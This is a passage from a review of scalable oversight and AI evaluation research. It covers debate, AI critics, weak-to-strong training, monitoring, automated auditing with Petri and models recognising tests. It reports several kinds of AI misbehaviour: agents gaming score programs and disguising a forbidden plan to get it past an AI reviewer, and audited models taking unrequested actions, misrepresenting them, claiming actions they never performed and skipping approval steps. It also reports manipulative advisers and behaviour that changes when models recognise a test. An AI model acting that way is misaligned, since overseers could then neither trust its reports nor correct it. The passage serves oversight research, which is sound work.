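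They also measured how closely people review code in leading open-source AI projects. The projects were producing more code, and human reviewers were writing fewer comments per line, especially about code from automated accounts. This suggests that reviewers are paying less attention to each line, although they may also be commenting less because the code has improved. Randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin, which Bodkin and colleagues cite, provide stronger evidence about understanding. Programmers who used AI while learning a new software library understood it less well and were worse at finding errors, and on average they did not finish significantly faster.

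Comprehension audits are meant to catch this. In an audit, the people responsible for a piece of AI-written research explain it without AI assistance. The auditors choose what Bodkin and colleagues call a contribution, such as a completed experiment or a change to how a company trains its models. A contribution can be any size. Even if hundreds of agents produced it, whoever directed them and accepted the results has to answer for all of it.

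At least one team member must understand each important aspect, but no one person needs to understand everything. The team must thoroughly understand the design, the implementation and how the work was carried out, but needs only good familiarity with the findings and their analysis. A team that fails can appeal. Until it fixes the problem, it must stop development and hold back any release that depends on the contribution. A team that fails repeatedly loses permission to release anything and must withdraw affected earlier releases.

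Auditors would check only a sample, which is enough to find widespread ignorance but not rare cases. Ten random audits have an 89% chance of finding at least one example if a company's staff fail to understand one contribution in five, but only a 2% chance if they fail to understand one in 500. Bodkin and colleagues intend the audits to find widespread ignorance. They also expect people to study their work more carefully if they might have to explain it, and cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked an automated system more thoroughly.

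Nobody has yet shown that the audits would work as intended. A team could give a fluent but wrong explanation, perhaps because its members had just learned it from the AI. The auditors would need to understand the work at least as well as the team does, and have time to study it, to notice the error. Even a team that correctly explains how an experiment works may misjudge what its results mean for safety.

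The audits would most directly address inattention. A team that approved code without reading it can usually pass by going back and reading it. If the team has read everything and still can't explain the design, the audit stops the work, which is safer than letting it continue but doesn't help anyone understand the design. The rule could also stop useful work. For example, a tenth-century workshop that had built a working air conditioner would fail its audit until someone learned enough physics to explain it.

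The audits don't require contributors to explain the root causes of a model's behaviour. Bodkin and colleagues contrast this with the licensing of nuclear operators, who must understand a machine whose theory is well established. A team could therefore pass an audit by explaining exactly how it trained a new agent, even if it couldn't predict what strategies the agent would choose.

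## Experiments in which AI helps people judge AI work

Hiring more reviewers corrects only some of the mistakes people make when they judge AI work. Researchers have therefore tried giving reviewers an AI assistant, which might point out flaws in the work or argue against it. To measure whether the assistant helps, researchers need to know which verdicts are right, but people most need help with work that nobody can grade. For this reason, as juan v points out in a LessWrong post, researchers cannot study oversight directly on the tasks that matter.

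### Sandwiching

The usual design for these experiments is called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, proposed in 2021. Researchers pick a task at which an AI is better than some people and worse than others. Non-experts and the AI each do the task alone, and then the non-experts do it with help from the AI but not from experts. Finally, experts grade all the work, or researchers check it against an answer key. If the assisted non-experts do nearly as well as experts, they have got good work out of a system that they could not have checked unaided.

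Bowman and colleagues ran an early trial with a chatbot that often made mistakes. Participants answered exam questions on academic and professional subjects, and questions about long passages they didn't have time to read in full. They questioned the chatbot without any special technique and decided how much of its output to believe. With its help, they did considerably better than they had alone and better than the chatbot alone, but still worse than experts.

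All the questions were multiple choice, so the right answer was always on the list. The trial therefore couldn't reproduce the hospital's problem, which was that the list left out an option.

Sandwiching also depends on having experts who know more than the AI. An engineer today could grade how well people who know no physics judge drawings of air conditioners with an AI's help, but nobody in the tenth century could have done so. Once an AI outperforms every expert, researchers have to assume that a method which helps amateurs judge work as well as experts do will also help experts judge the AI's work.

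### AI critics of summaries and code

Reviewers can often check a flaw quickly once someone has pointed it out. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to write critiques by imitating human-written ones. Reviewers who saw the AI's critiques found about 50% more flaws in short summaries than reviewers who didn't. The critiques helped with both ordinary summaries and ones that people had deliberately made misleading.

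Writers had planted the flaws in the misleading summaries, but nobody had foreseen the mistakes that the critic showed reviewers in the ordinary ones. Those mistakes were easy to confirm, though, because reviewers could compare the summary with the original text. Saunders and colleagues also found signs that models could sometimes detect a flaw in an answer without describing it in a critique. A reviewer who relies on critiques would miss those flaws.

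McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, extended the method to programming in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). They paid people to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug as if they had just found it. People then compared several critiques of the same code, and the team used these comparisons to train the final critic with RLHF.

People preferred the AI's critiques to human ones 63% of the time on code with naturally occurring bugs, and the AI caught more of these bugs than paid human reviewers. It also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with the AI caught about as many bugs as the AI alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. McAleese and colleagues presented these results as the first demonstration that scalable oversight could help people assess answers to real tasks that users give an assistant. Earlier trials had mostly used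 multiple-choice questions about short stories.

The researchers knew what the inserted bugs were, so they could check whether a critique had found them, and the natural bugs made the test more realistic. But people still decided which critiques were good. If a critic had described a real flaw in terms nobody could follow, people would have preferred other critiques in these comparisons, and training would have discouraged such descriptions.

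### Using one assistant to train the next

If people can train an assistant on work they can judge, it can help them judge harder work, and they can train a better assistant on the resulting ratings. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) called this recursive reward modelling in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. Each stage is a round of RLHF in which people rate the new assistant's work with help from earlier ones.

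The hospital staff, for example, could first train one agent to trace how a plan would change each of the hospital's records and another to estimate what would happen to patients. They can judge both agents' work on past cases. They would then use both reports to rate whole plans for the emergency department. The change to the clock would stand out, because the first report would show a shorter recorded wait and the second would show that no patient would see a doctor sooner.

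Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) tested a related procedure in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*. A model summarised short sections of a novel, then summarised those summaries, and so on until it had a summary of the whole book. People who rated the later summaries read the earlier ones instead of the book, which saved them many hours. The final summaries were as good as human-written ones for about 5% of books.

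People who had read the whole book could grade the result, so this was another task with an independent check. The trial also shows a weakness of the method. If a section summary leaves out a murder, the raters at the next level can't tell that it is missing. Similarly, in recursive reward modelling, an early assistant that consistently overlooked one kind of harm would affect every later rating people made with its help.

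The code critic went through one round of this process. It was trained on people's ratings and then helped people rate code. Neither experiment shows what would happen over many rounds.

### Debate trials

A critic that invents a flaw has no opponent to correct it. In debate, the opposing AI gains by exposing the invention.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested whether debate between AIs helps less-informed judges find the right answer in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Two AIs that had read a short story argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge had not read the story but could see the AIs' quotations from it, and software marked the quotations that were genuine. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time and AI judges 76%. Without the story or a debate, human judges were right 60% of the time and AI judges 48%.

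Much of that gain could have come from the quotations, since a judge who hasn't read the text will learn from any true passage. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used AI judges and tested a wider range of tasks, including mathematics and logic problems where the judge could see everything the debaters saw. On every task, debate did better than consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. Compared with having the judge answer alone, debate helped reliably only when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see. Results on the other tasks were mixed. The evidence is therefore stronger that debate can pass facts to a judge than that it can make up for a judge's weaker reasoning.

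In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) varied the strength of the judges and debaters across more than a dozen models. More capable judges did better on three of four sets of questions and about the same on the fourth. More capable debaters were no better at winning. If this holds for stronger systems, it is encouraging, because persuasive debaters would not overwhelm a good judge. However, each set had only 20 questions, and the debaters always opposed each other, which capable AIs might not do.

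In all these trials, the experimenters chose the question and two possible answers in advance, knowing which was right. The debaters could make unexpected arguments but couldn't introduce new options. If two AIs had debated whether the hospital should hire staff or introduce telephone triage, even a perfect judge wouldn't have learned about the clock. To test whether debate helps with unforeseen strategies, trials would have to let debaters propose and attack strategies of their own.

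### A weaker AI that warns the user

Judges in these debates know that one side is wrong, but people who use an AI at work usually don't know whether it is trying to mislead them. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a second AI could warn them.

In the experiment, 120 people each discussed four decisions with an AI: whom to hire, which files a coding agent could access, which business plan to present and which fund to invest in. In two of the four conversations, chosen at random, the AI had a hidden aim, such as getting the person to hire the weaker candidate. Some participants had a "warden", a less capable model that read the conversation and could send them private advice. The warden couldn't see the other AI's private reasoning or block its messages.

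The manipulative AI succeeded 65.4% of the time without the warden and 30.4% of the time with it. The warden reduced successful manipulation by 38 to 45 percentage points in three of the four tasks. It helped least in the hiring task, where the 19-point reduction could have been due to chance.

The warden also led people to reject good advice, so honest AIs succeeded 8.6 percentage points less often when it was present. In the investment task, it sometimes treated an honest adviser's interest in the best average return as a sign of manipulation. If following bad advice and rejecting good advice are equally harmful, the warden does more good than harm only when more than about one in five AIs is manipulative, because it prevents 35 bad decisions per 100 manipulative conversations and causes 8.6 per 100 honest ones. This calculation somewhat overstates the harm, since people whom the warden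 made wary of sharing files typically offered narrower access instead of refusing.

The experimenters decided which candidate was weaker and which fund was worse, but let the AI choose its arguments. This makes the trial closer to real oversight than a debate between two fixed answers. Its results support using a weaker AI to notice when someone is pushing a person towards a choice. They provide much less evidence about choices whose consequences neither the person nor the weaker AI could predict.

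### How success changes as the gap grows

An assistant that works today may fail against a much stronger AI. Engels and colleagues tried to estimate how quickly the chance of successful oversight falls as the AI being overseen gets stronger. They used the Elo system, which rates chess players so that the difference between two ratings gives the expected result. A player rated 400 points below an opponent should win about one game in 11.

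Engels and colleagues had language models play four games, each with an overseer and an opponent trying to defeat it. Every model played both roles against the others, which gave it one rating as an overseer and another as an opponent. They then plotted these ratings against the models' general ability, which they took from a public ranking of chatbots. In the simplest case, the overseer ratings lie on one straight line and the opponent ratings on another. If the overseers' line is steeper, oversight gets easier as both sides improve.

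They then applied the lines to a chain of oversight in which each trusted AI checks a slightly stronger successor. For a final system 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, they estimated these chances that every step succeeds, using the best number of steps for each game:

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the right one of two answers | 51.7% |
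| Mafia | Identify the hidden killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a deliberately hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% |

Debate looks much safer than the other games, but a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time.

One of their invented cases shows how the estimate works. Suppose the final AI is 500 points above the first overseer in general ability and 300 points above it in the game itself. If each point of general ability adds one point of skill in either role, the game must favour overseers by 200 points when both sides are equally able. With n equal steps, each overseer faces an opponent that is 500/n points more able. Its disadvantage in the game is therefore

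d = 500/n − 200,

and it wins with probability 1/(1 + 10^(d/400)). The whole chain succeeds only if every overseer wins.

| Steps | Overseer's disadvantage at each step | Chance of success at each step | Chance that all steps succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 50 | 43% | 18% |
| 3 | −33 | 55% | 16% |
| 4 | −75 | 61% | 14% |

Smaller steps are easier, but more of them have to succeed. Two steps work best here, and they still fail more than four times in five. If the game favoured equally able overseers by 800 points instead of 200, three steps would succeed about 93% of the time. Changing the number of steps can't improve the success rate nearly as much, so developers would gain more by finding forms of oversight that strongly favour the overseer. Even 93% falls far short of the safety standards for other dangerous technologies. Engels and colleagues mention a US limit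 for nuclear reactors of less than one case of core damage per 10,000 years of operation.

The formula assumes that an AI that passes its check becomes a trustworthy overseer. It also treats the steps as independent, although the overseers may miss the same problems. The ratings may measure something other than skill at deception. In Backdoor Code, more capable models were better at writing hidden faults that worked, but their working faults were no more likely to get past the overseer. The models date from early 2025 or before, and the researchers had instructed them to play a malicious role.

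Wargames comes closest to the problem of unforeseen strategies because the AI, which proposes five actions a month, can try anything it can describe, such as winning the confidence of a particular scientist. But another language model narrates the story and decides whether the AI escapes, so a strategy that the narrator couldn't understand would probably fail in the game even if it would have worked in reality. The other three games have definite answers but give the AI much less room to invent strategies.

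### Learning from a weaker supervisor

In weak-to-strong training, developers try to get a stronger AI to learn well from an overseer's judgments even though some of them will be wrong. In experiments, a small model stands in for the human overseer. Researchers train it on a task and have it label new examples, some of which it labels incorrectly. They train a larger model on those labels. For comparison, they train another copy of the larger model on the correct labels.

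The usual measure is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

gap recovered = (student − weak supervisor) / (strong model with correct labels − weak supervisor).

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 75%, and the strong model trained on correct labels 80%, the student has recovered 0.75 of the gap. A student that copied its supervisor would score 0.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this experiment in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). When a GPT-2-level model supervised GPT-4, the student came close to GPT-3.5's performance on language tasks, provided the training let it keep its own confident answers when they conflicted with the labels. A student can beat its supervisor because it already knows much from reading text, and the labels mainly show it which task to do. Scattered mistakes in the labels do limited damage, but the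 student can learn a consistent mistake as if it were part of the task. If the hospital staff rated every plan by the recorded wait, a strong student could learn that rule perfectly and recommend moving the clock to make the recorded wait shorter.

The researchers can measure how much of the gap the student has recovered only because they know the correct labels, which an overseer of a superhuman system would not have.

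### Agents that search for better methods

Once researchers have a score like this, they can let AI agents search for better training methods. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 work on weak-to-strong training for five days. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments, shared findings and submitted results to a program that returned the share of the gap they had recovered. On a task of predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, two of the researchers had spent seven days adjusting earlier methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. The agents recovered 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000.

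This experiment, unlike the debates and multiple-choice tests, produced strategies that nobody had foreseen. Some approaches worked even though the researchers had expected them to fail, and a few ideas seemed "alien" to them. One such idea was to keep only training examples whose labels fitted how the strong model already grouped similar text. The agents could try it and get a score, so nobody had to predict from a description whether it would work.

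The agents also cheated in unforeseen ways. In a mathematics task, they found that the most common answer to a problem was often correct. In a programming task, they identified which solutions came from the same AI model and which models tended to be right. Neither trick needs the weak supervisor, so a high score would not have shown that a strong model can learn from a weak one. The researchers therefore kept these two tasks out of the main search and used them only to test whether methods from the chat task carried over.

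The best idea carried over to both tasks, while another worked for mathematics but failed for code. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. The 0.97 may also overstate the agents' performance, because they could submit as often as they liked and learn something about the correct answers from each score. An overseer without those answers could not give an agent such scores.

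### Testing fixes for known failures

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a later Anthropic study, applied the same approach to ten known faults in AI behaviour, including deception, flattery of users and reward hacking. For each fault, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature and looked for ways to retrain a small model. Trying a method took about half an hour on one processor, so the agents could try hundreds. In the study by Si and colleagues, a person took about 100 hours to try a single research idea.

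Several precautions made it harder to get a good score without fixing the fault. Each fault had three to five tests, and the agents' score was the geometric mean of the improvements. With two tests, for example, a method that closed 90% of the gap to a perfect result on one and none of it on the other would score 0, while a method that closed 40% on both would score 40%. The researchers rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's general abilities. Before seeing any results, the agents had to write a short paper explaining their method, and a separate AI checked that the code matched the paper.

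For all ten faults, the top method also beat the untreated model on a test that the agents had never seen. When the agents had only one test to aim at, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests. This is another example of Goodhart's law, and using several tests appears to have reduced the problem.

The study compared the agents with people on seven of the faults. Twenty-eight researchers, who had worked on AI safety for two and a half years on average, submitted 30 ideas and could spend up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead. On three of the seven, no human idea scored above zero while preserving the model's general abilities.

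The agents had two advantages in this comparison. They could revise their ideas after every trial, while people had to submit theirs without seeing any results. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 noisy scores. If all 150 methods were equally good and chance typically moved a score by two points, the highest would still look about five points better than it was. People submitted only about four ideas per fault, so they had fewer chances to benefit from luck. Chen and colleagues therefore present the result as a reason to divide the work, with people choosing the tests, agents searching for methods and people refining what the agents find.

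The researchers started 30 searches from human ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30, and found no measurable difference in how well the two groups did. In the earlier weak-to-strong study, agents with distinct starting directions had done better than agents without them. The newsletter Import AI (2026) covered that study in April and described choosing directions as "the only meaningful role a human played". By August, agents seemed not to need human direction, at least on problems with good tests and a large literature.

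Most of the winning methods were probably not very surprising, because the agents tended to settle on whatever approach dominated the literature. For flattery, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-flattering answers. When the researchers accepted only ideas that another AI rated as novel, a separate audit of the models' conversations found that the agents' best treatment was much better for power-seeking but worse for flattery.

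The researchers confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods. In most of these cases, an agent resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Other agents copied the format of the tests into the training data or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the AI reviewer. Only one of the 39 methods reached the top three for its fault. An AI monitor looked for cheating, and the agents were not trying very hard to avoid it.

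Direct testing spares people much of the work of judging plans. Bowkis and colleagues worry about research in which success is defined by flawed human judgement. Here, success is measured by tests, so a reviewer who misunderstands a method can't make it pass or fail. Failed methods also do no harm, because the agents retrain small models that nobody uses. But somebody has to choose the tests, and they could choose badly. The hospital's agent, for example, would have done very well on a test of recorded waiting times. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that agents have no target when a failure is unknown or too rare for anyone to have built a test. They also expect slower progress on failures that appear only after days of work, because each trial would take so long.

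In a further test of the method, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, using only about 2,400 training examples. In an automated audit for the ten faults, the improved model scored 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full training. This shows that a somewhat weaker AI can correct known faults in a stronger one when people supply a good test, but the gap between the two models was very small.

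### What AI companies use in practice

Bodkin and colleagues claimed in October 2026 that no leading AI company was documented as using scalable oversight protocols in production, but they did not describe how they had searched. Whether they are right depends on what counts as such a protocol.

OpenAI's *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI code reviewer, a clear example of AI helping people to judge AI work. Maja Trębacz, who had also worked on the 2024 code critic, called the system "scalable oversight in practice". In a talk with the same title, Trębacz (2025) said that it reviews every proposed change to OpenAI's internal code and that more than 80% of developers' reactions to its comments are positive. If helping people to check AI-written code counts as scalable oversight, the claim by Bodkin and colleagues is wrong.

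The claim that nobody uses debate or recursive reward modelling is probably right. The published accounts of OpenAI's system describe an AI reviewer, with no opposing AI to challenge its comments and no chain of assistants. But companies do not publish everything they do, so the lack of documents can't rule out that someone uses these methods.

The OpenAI figures also don't measure how many serious faults the reviewer misses, because developers can react only to the comments they see. Developers may also like a comment that is wrong. The reviewer and the AI that writes the code are part of the same model, so they may share blind spots. Trębacz also warns that developers could come to rely too much on the reviewer and that models might learn to exploit its checks.

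Companies also use AI to monitor their agents. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, collects what the companies have disclosed. Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week, or one or two of every thousand records. Other AI systems filter and summarise the flagged records, and people then read about 50 of them, which is one in 2,000 flagged records and at most about one in a million of all records. If each flagged record took ten minutes to read, reading them all would require more than 400 full-time reviewers.

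Unlike in the experiments described earlier, where a person judged every case with an AI's help, AI systems here decide which cases a person will see. The code critic's mistakes could mislead a reviewer who was looking at the code, but if a monitor misses a harmful strategy, the reviewer never sees it. Pistillo and colleagues also report that AI systems already supply some of the rewards used in training. This resembles recursive reward modelling without its most important part, a person who makes the judgement with the assistants' help.

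Better oversight can also make AI development more dangerous. The 2026 Singapore Consensus warns that developers could also use methods for supervising highly capable systems to build systems that people cannot reliably monitor. In code review, for instance, suppose an AI reviewer halves the proportion of faults that get through, and the company responds by accepting three times as much code. The number of faults that get through would then rise by half.

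## Searching for unforeseen behaviour before a system is used

AI critics and reviewers help people judge work they have already been shown, but nobody had shown the hospital staff the option of moving the clock. Some techniques try to add to the overseer's list of possible behaviours by generating ones that nobody proposed and showing them to people before the system acts.

### Asking people to rate imagined behaviour

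Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, introduced an early technique of this kind, called ReQueST. It assumes a user who can recognise good and unsafe situations but cannot list them all in advance. It works as follows:

1. An agent moves around at random, and the developers use the record to train a simulator, which predicts what would follow from any action.
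2. A program searches the simulator for imagined trajectories that are worth asking about.
3. The user labels each step of these trajectories as good, neutral or unsafe.
4. The developers train a reward model on the labels, then return to step 2 until the user is satisfied with what the reward model treats as good and bad.
5. The agent starts work, using the simulator and the reward model to plan.

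In step 2, the program looks for trajectories with the highest predicted reward, the lowest predicted reward, the most disagreement among several copies of the reward model, and the least similarity to anything the user has already labelled. The search for the highest predicted reward matters most for unforeseen strategies, because it shows the user what an agent would do if it maximised the reward predicted by the current model. If the hospital had a good enough simulator, this search would find the later clock, and the staff could label it as bad before it affected any patient.

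Each search looks for the trajectory τ that maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ),

where J measures how well τ fits the aim of the search, p is how likely the simulator considers τ, and λ sets how much likelihood counts. A low λ allows strange trajectories, which may teach the reward model more but can be impossible for a person to interpret. A high λ keeps them realistic but may exclude the surprises that the search is meant to find. The best setting varied between tasks.

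In one test, an agent had to cross a square to reach a goal without entering a trap. It started near the goal in training and near the trap in the final test. At first, the reward model wrongly predicted high reward for continuing up and to the right, past the goal. The search therefore proposed going to the upper right corner, and the user labelled this as neutral, which corrected the error. The final reward model identified every unsafe position, and the agent never entered the trap. Agents that had learned only from real trajectories had no information about the trap and failed 75% of the time.

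This test suited ReQueST. Reddy and colleagues had supplied a ready-made simulator that let the search place the agent anywhere in the square, which made the trap easy to find. When training and testing started from the same place, ReQueST did no better than the alternatives. The test also replaced human users with programs that always had the right label.

### Trying it with real people

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) replaced the simulated users with paid contractors. The agent had to collect three apples in a three-dimensional arena with a cliff at the edge. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours in total exploring the arena to provide data for the simulator. Rating the imagined clips took only another ten hours.

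An agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning fell off the cliff more than 900 times before it learned not to. Training with ReQueST led to 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events, all of them mistakes that contractors made while exploring. But the ReQueST agent was less capable, collecting two apples on average instead of three.

In a second arena, the distance between two blocks determined the reward the agent received. The ordinary agent barely attempted the task and instead pushed the blocks apart, which fixed its reward at a high level, much as the hospital's agent did with the clock. ReQueST produced the only agent that could do the task. The experiment shows that people can teach an agent to avoid tampering without letting it tamper first. But the researchers already knew that the blocks were a danger and had told the contractors to give low ratings to any approach to them, so the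 experiment doesn't show that the search would have revealed a kind of tampering nobody had thought of.

The simulator limits what the search can find. If the hospital trained the simulator on records of its staff's ordinary work, those records would contain no case of anyone changing the timing software, so the simulator could not predict that changing it shortens the recorded wait. The option would then be missing from both the simulator and the staff's list.

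The people rating the clips also have to recognise harm. Rahtz and colleagues think it is reasonable to expect this for current tasks but warn that future systems might tamper in ways that people cannot recognise. Reddy and colleagues expect users to struggle with long-term tasks such as running a public transport system or planning a course of drugs, and suggest combining ReQueST with recursive reward modelling.

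### Automated auditing of language models

A language model can act in so many environments that no one simulator could cover them. In automated auditing, another language model makes up the environment as it goes along. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) is an open-source tool for this. A researcher writes a seed instruction, usually a few sentences describing a situation. In one of Petri's examples, an AI that advises doctors finds a memo saying that administrators monitor its recommendations and will shut it down if it favours expensive treatments. The AI can turn the monitoring off, and the researcher wants to know whether it will.

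One model, the auditor, tests another, the target, by writing its instructions, sending it messages as the user and inventing the result each time it uses a tool. If an approach leads nowhere, the auditor can rewind the conversation and try another. A third model, the judge, scores the transcript on 36 scales, including one for deceiving the user and a general one for anything concerning. People then read the transcripts with the most interesting scores.

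Petri's first release had 111 seed instructions, which Anthropic used to test 14 models. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 more. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute uses it to study whether models would sabotage AI research. With the third version, Anthropic handed Petri over to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that others would regard its results as neutral.

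### What the audits turned up

Because the target decides what to do in the situation the researcher describes, an audit can reveal a strategy that the researcher had not imagined. In the first Petri runs, some models that had powerful tools and instructions to act on their own reported their fictional employers' wrongdoing to outsiders. Anthropic had already seen this in earlier automated audits. Its researchers read the new transcripts and designed variations to test possible causes of the behaviour. In one, the company was releasing clean water into the ocean, and the documents stated that this was harmless. Some models still tried to report it, though less often, which suggests that they were partly responding to a familiar kind of story.

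In the second version, Grok 4 scored high for deceiving users. The judge scored deception and unrequested action separately. Anthropic found the connection by reading the transcripts, in which the model repeatedly took actions nobody had requested and then misrepresented them when questioned.

When Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues made Petri's scenarios more lifelike in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 sometimes reported actions it had not performed, and it skipped approval steps that appeared only in the more realistic instructions. Shorter audits had given it less opportunity to do either.

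Anyone who read the transcripts could recognise all of these strategies. Automated auditing therefore provides good evidence that searching can find behaviour people had not specified, but not that it can find strategies people could not evaluate.

### The limits of the auditor and the judge

People still choose where to search. In 2025, Anthropic found that models were poor at inventing realistic scenarios from scratch and that Petri worked best with specific instructions. An audit could reveal that the target moves the clock even if the hospital staff hadn't thought of that possibility, but someone would have to think of giving the target access to the timing software. Models have improved since Anthropic's finding, and the agents in the study by Chen and colleagues chose their own research directions, but they had good tests to aim at, which an auditor looking for unknown failures lacks.

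The auditor's knowledge also limits what an audit can find. Like the language model that narrates Wargames, the auditor invents the results of the target's actions, so a strategy it doesn't understand will probably fail in the audit even if it would work in reality. Anthropic mentions a more ordinary version of this problem, which is that an auditor may be unable to work out what complicated software would do.

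The judge can also miss harm or be inconsistent. When the same model scored the same transcripts twice, the correlation between its scores was typically only 0.75 to 0.85. GPT-5 gave OpenAI's models lower scores for misaligned behaviour than other judges did. People may never see harm that the judge misses, as with the AI monitors that companies use.

### What a clean test proves

Suppose an agent completes 3,000 independent test runs without a failure. If its true failure rate were 0.1%, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.999^3,000, or about 5%. At any higher rate, the chance would be lower, so statisticians call 0.1% the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. After n runs without a failure, the bound is about 3/n.

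| Clean runs | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero. But 3,000 runs without a failure cannot rule out a rate of 1,000 failures per million uses, which matters a great deal if a single failure could be a disaster.

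Even this bound assumes that the runs are independent. If the 3,000 runs consist of 30 scenarios repeated 100 times each, and the scenario determines whether the agent fails, the test covers only 30 independent cases and the bound rises to about 10%. The bound also assumes that the judge recognises every failure. If the judge recognises only half of them, the bound doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%. If it never recognises a certain kind of harm, the test gives no bound on that kind.

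Finally, the tests have to resemble actual use. An auditor deliberately sets up situations in which a model might misbehave, so the share of audits in which it does misbehave does not show how often it will do so in ordinary work. Anthropic therefore warns that Petri's scores are useful mainly for comparing models.

### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in a test

A model might refuse a dangerous request 99 times and comply on the hundredth, so a tester who tried it once would probably see only a refusal. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) measures how likely each request is to produce a bad response, even if it never did so in the test. It then uses the most dangerous requests in a small test to forecast how dangerous the worst request will be among many more.

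Let p be the probability of a bad response to the worst of n requests. Their method assumes that −log p shrinks as a power of n. For example, suppose it halves each time the number of requests grows tenfold, which is the same as taking the square root of p:

| Requests | Chance of a bad response to the worst request | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 10% | Forecast |
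| 100,000 | 32% | Forecast |

A tester who sent each of the 1,000 requests once would probably see nothing wrong, but the trend would point to problems later. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit the trend to the ten highest probabilities in the test.

One test of the method used requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When 900 requests were used to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were correct to within a factor of ten. Across all test sizes, however, the average error on a logarithmic scale corresponded to a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been much further off. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that used all the requests instead of only the worst ones. The lower rate is an advantage because forecasts that are too low give developers false confidence.

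They also gave a model 100,000 sets of instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. On average, the forecasts missed the model's highest probability of choosing the bad answer by five percentage points. The error rose to 14 points when no instructions in the test had made the bad answer more likely than the alternative, which is when forecasts matter most. A model may also act differently as an agent than its answers to such questions suggest.

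The simulated deployments were at most about a thousand times larger than the tests. The method also assumes that future requests resemble the tested ones, but people trying to misuse a model will change their requests until something works. Unforeseen strategies pose a more basic difficulty, because somebody has to define a bad behaviour before anyone can measure its probability. The hospital could not have forecast how often its agent would move the clock without first thinking that it might do so.

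### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave better in a test because it recognises the test. Suppose a model recognises 95% of its tests and always behaves well in those. Only about 150 of 3,000 clean runs would then be evidence of how it behaves in use, and the upper bound on its rate of bad behaviour would rise from 0.1% to 2%. If it recognised 20% of its tests, the bound would rise only to 0.125%.

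*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) measures whether models recognise tests by counting how often they mention being tested and by asking them to tell tests from real use. Ahlqvist and colleagues cite audits in which some models voiced suspicion 17–21% of the time. This is a minimum, because a model may notice a test without mentioning it. When asked to compare an audit with a real conversation, models picked the real one about 95% of the time, but they may not think about the difference while working. Researchers don't know which figure is closer to how often models recognise tests during their work. The problem already affects safety decisions. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a leading model because the model mentioned being tested so often.

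One response is to make the tests more realistic. In Petri 2.0, Anthropic rewrote the seed instructions and added a filter that sends implausible messages back to the auditor. Together, these changes reduced Claude models' mentions of testing by a median of 47.3%. Several models also took fewer unrequested actions, but the opportunities to misbehave had become so hard to notice that some models missed them, so greater safety probably wasn't the reason.

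Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave the auditor real instructions, tool descriptions and code from deployed systems. In audits for reward hacking, this raised the rate at which models mistook the audit for the real conversation from 4.6% to 32.8%, where 50% would mean that they couldn't tell the difference. The rate of reward hacking did not change significantly. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* found that better user messages alone did not make whole audits more convincing, because the harmful scenarios and the unnatural course of the conversations still revealed that they were audits.

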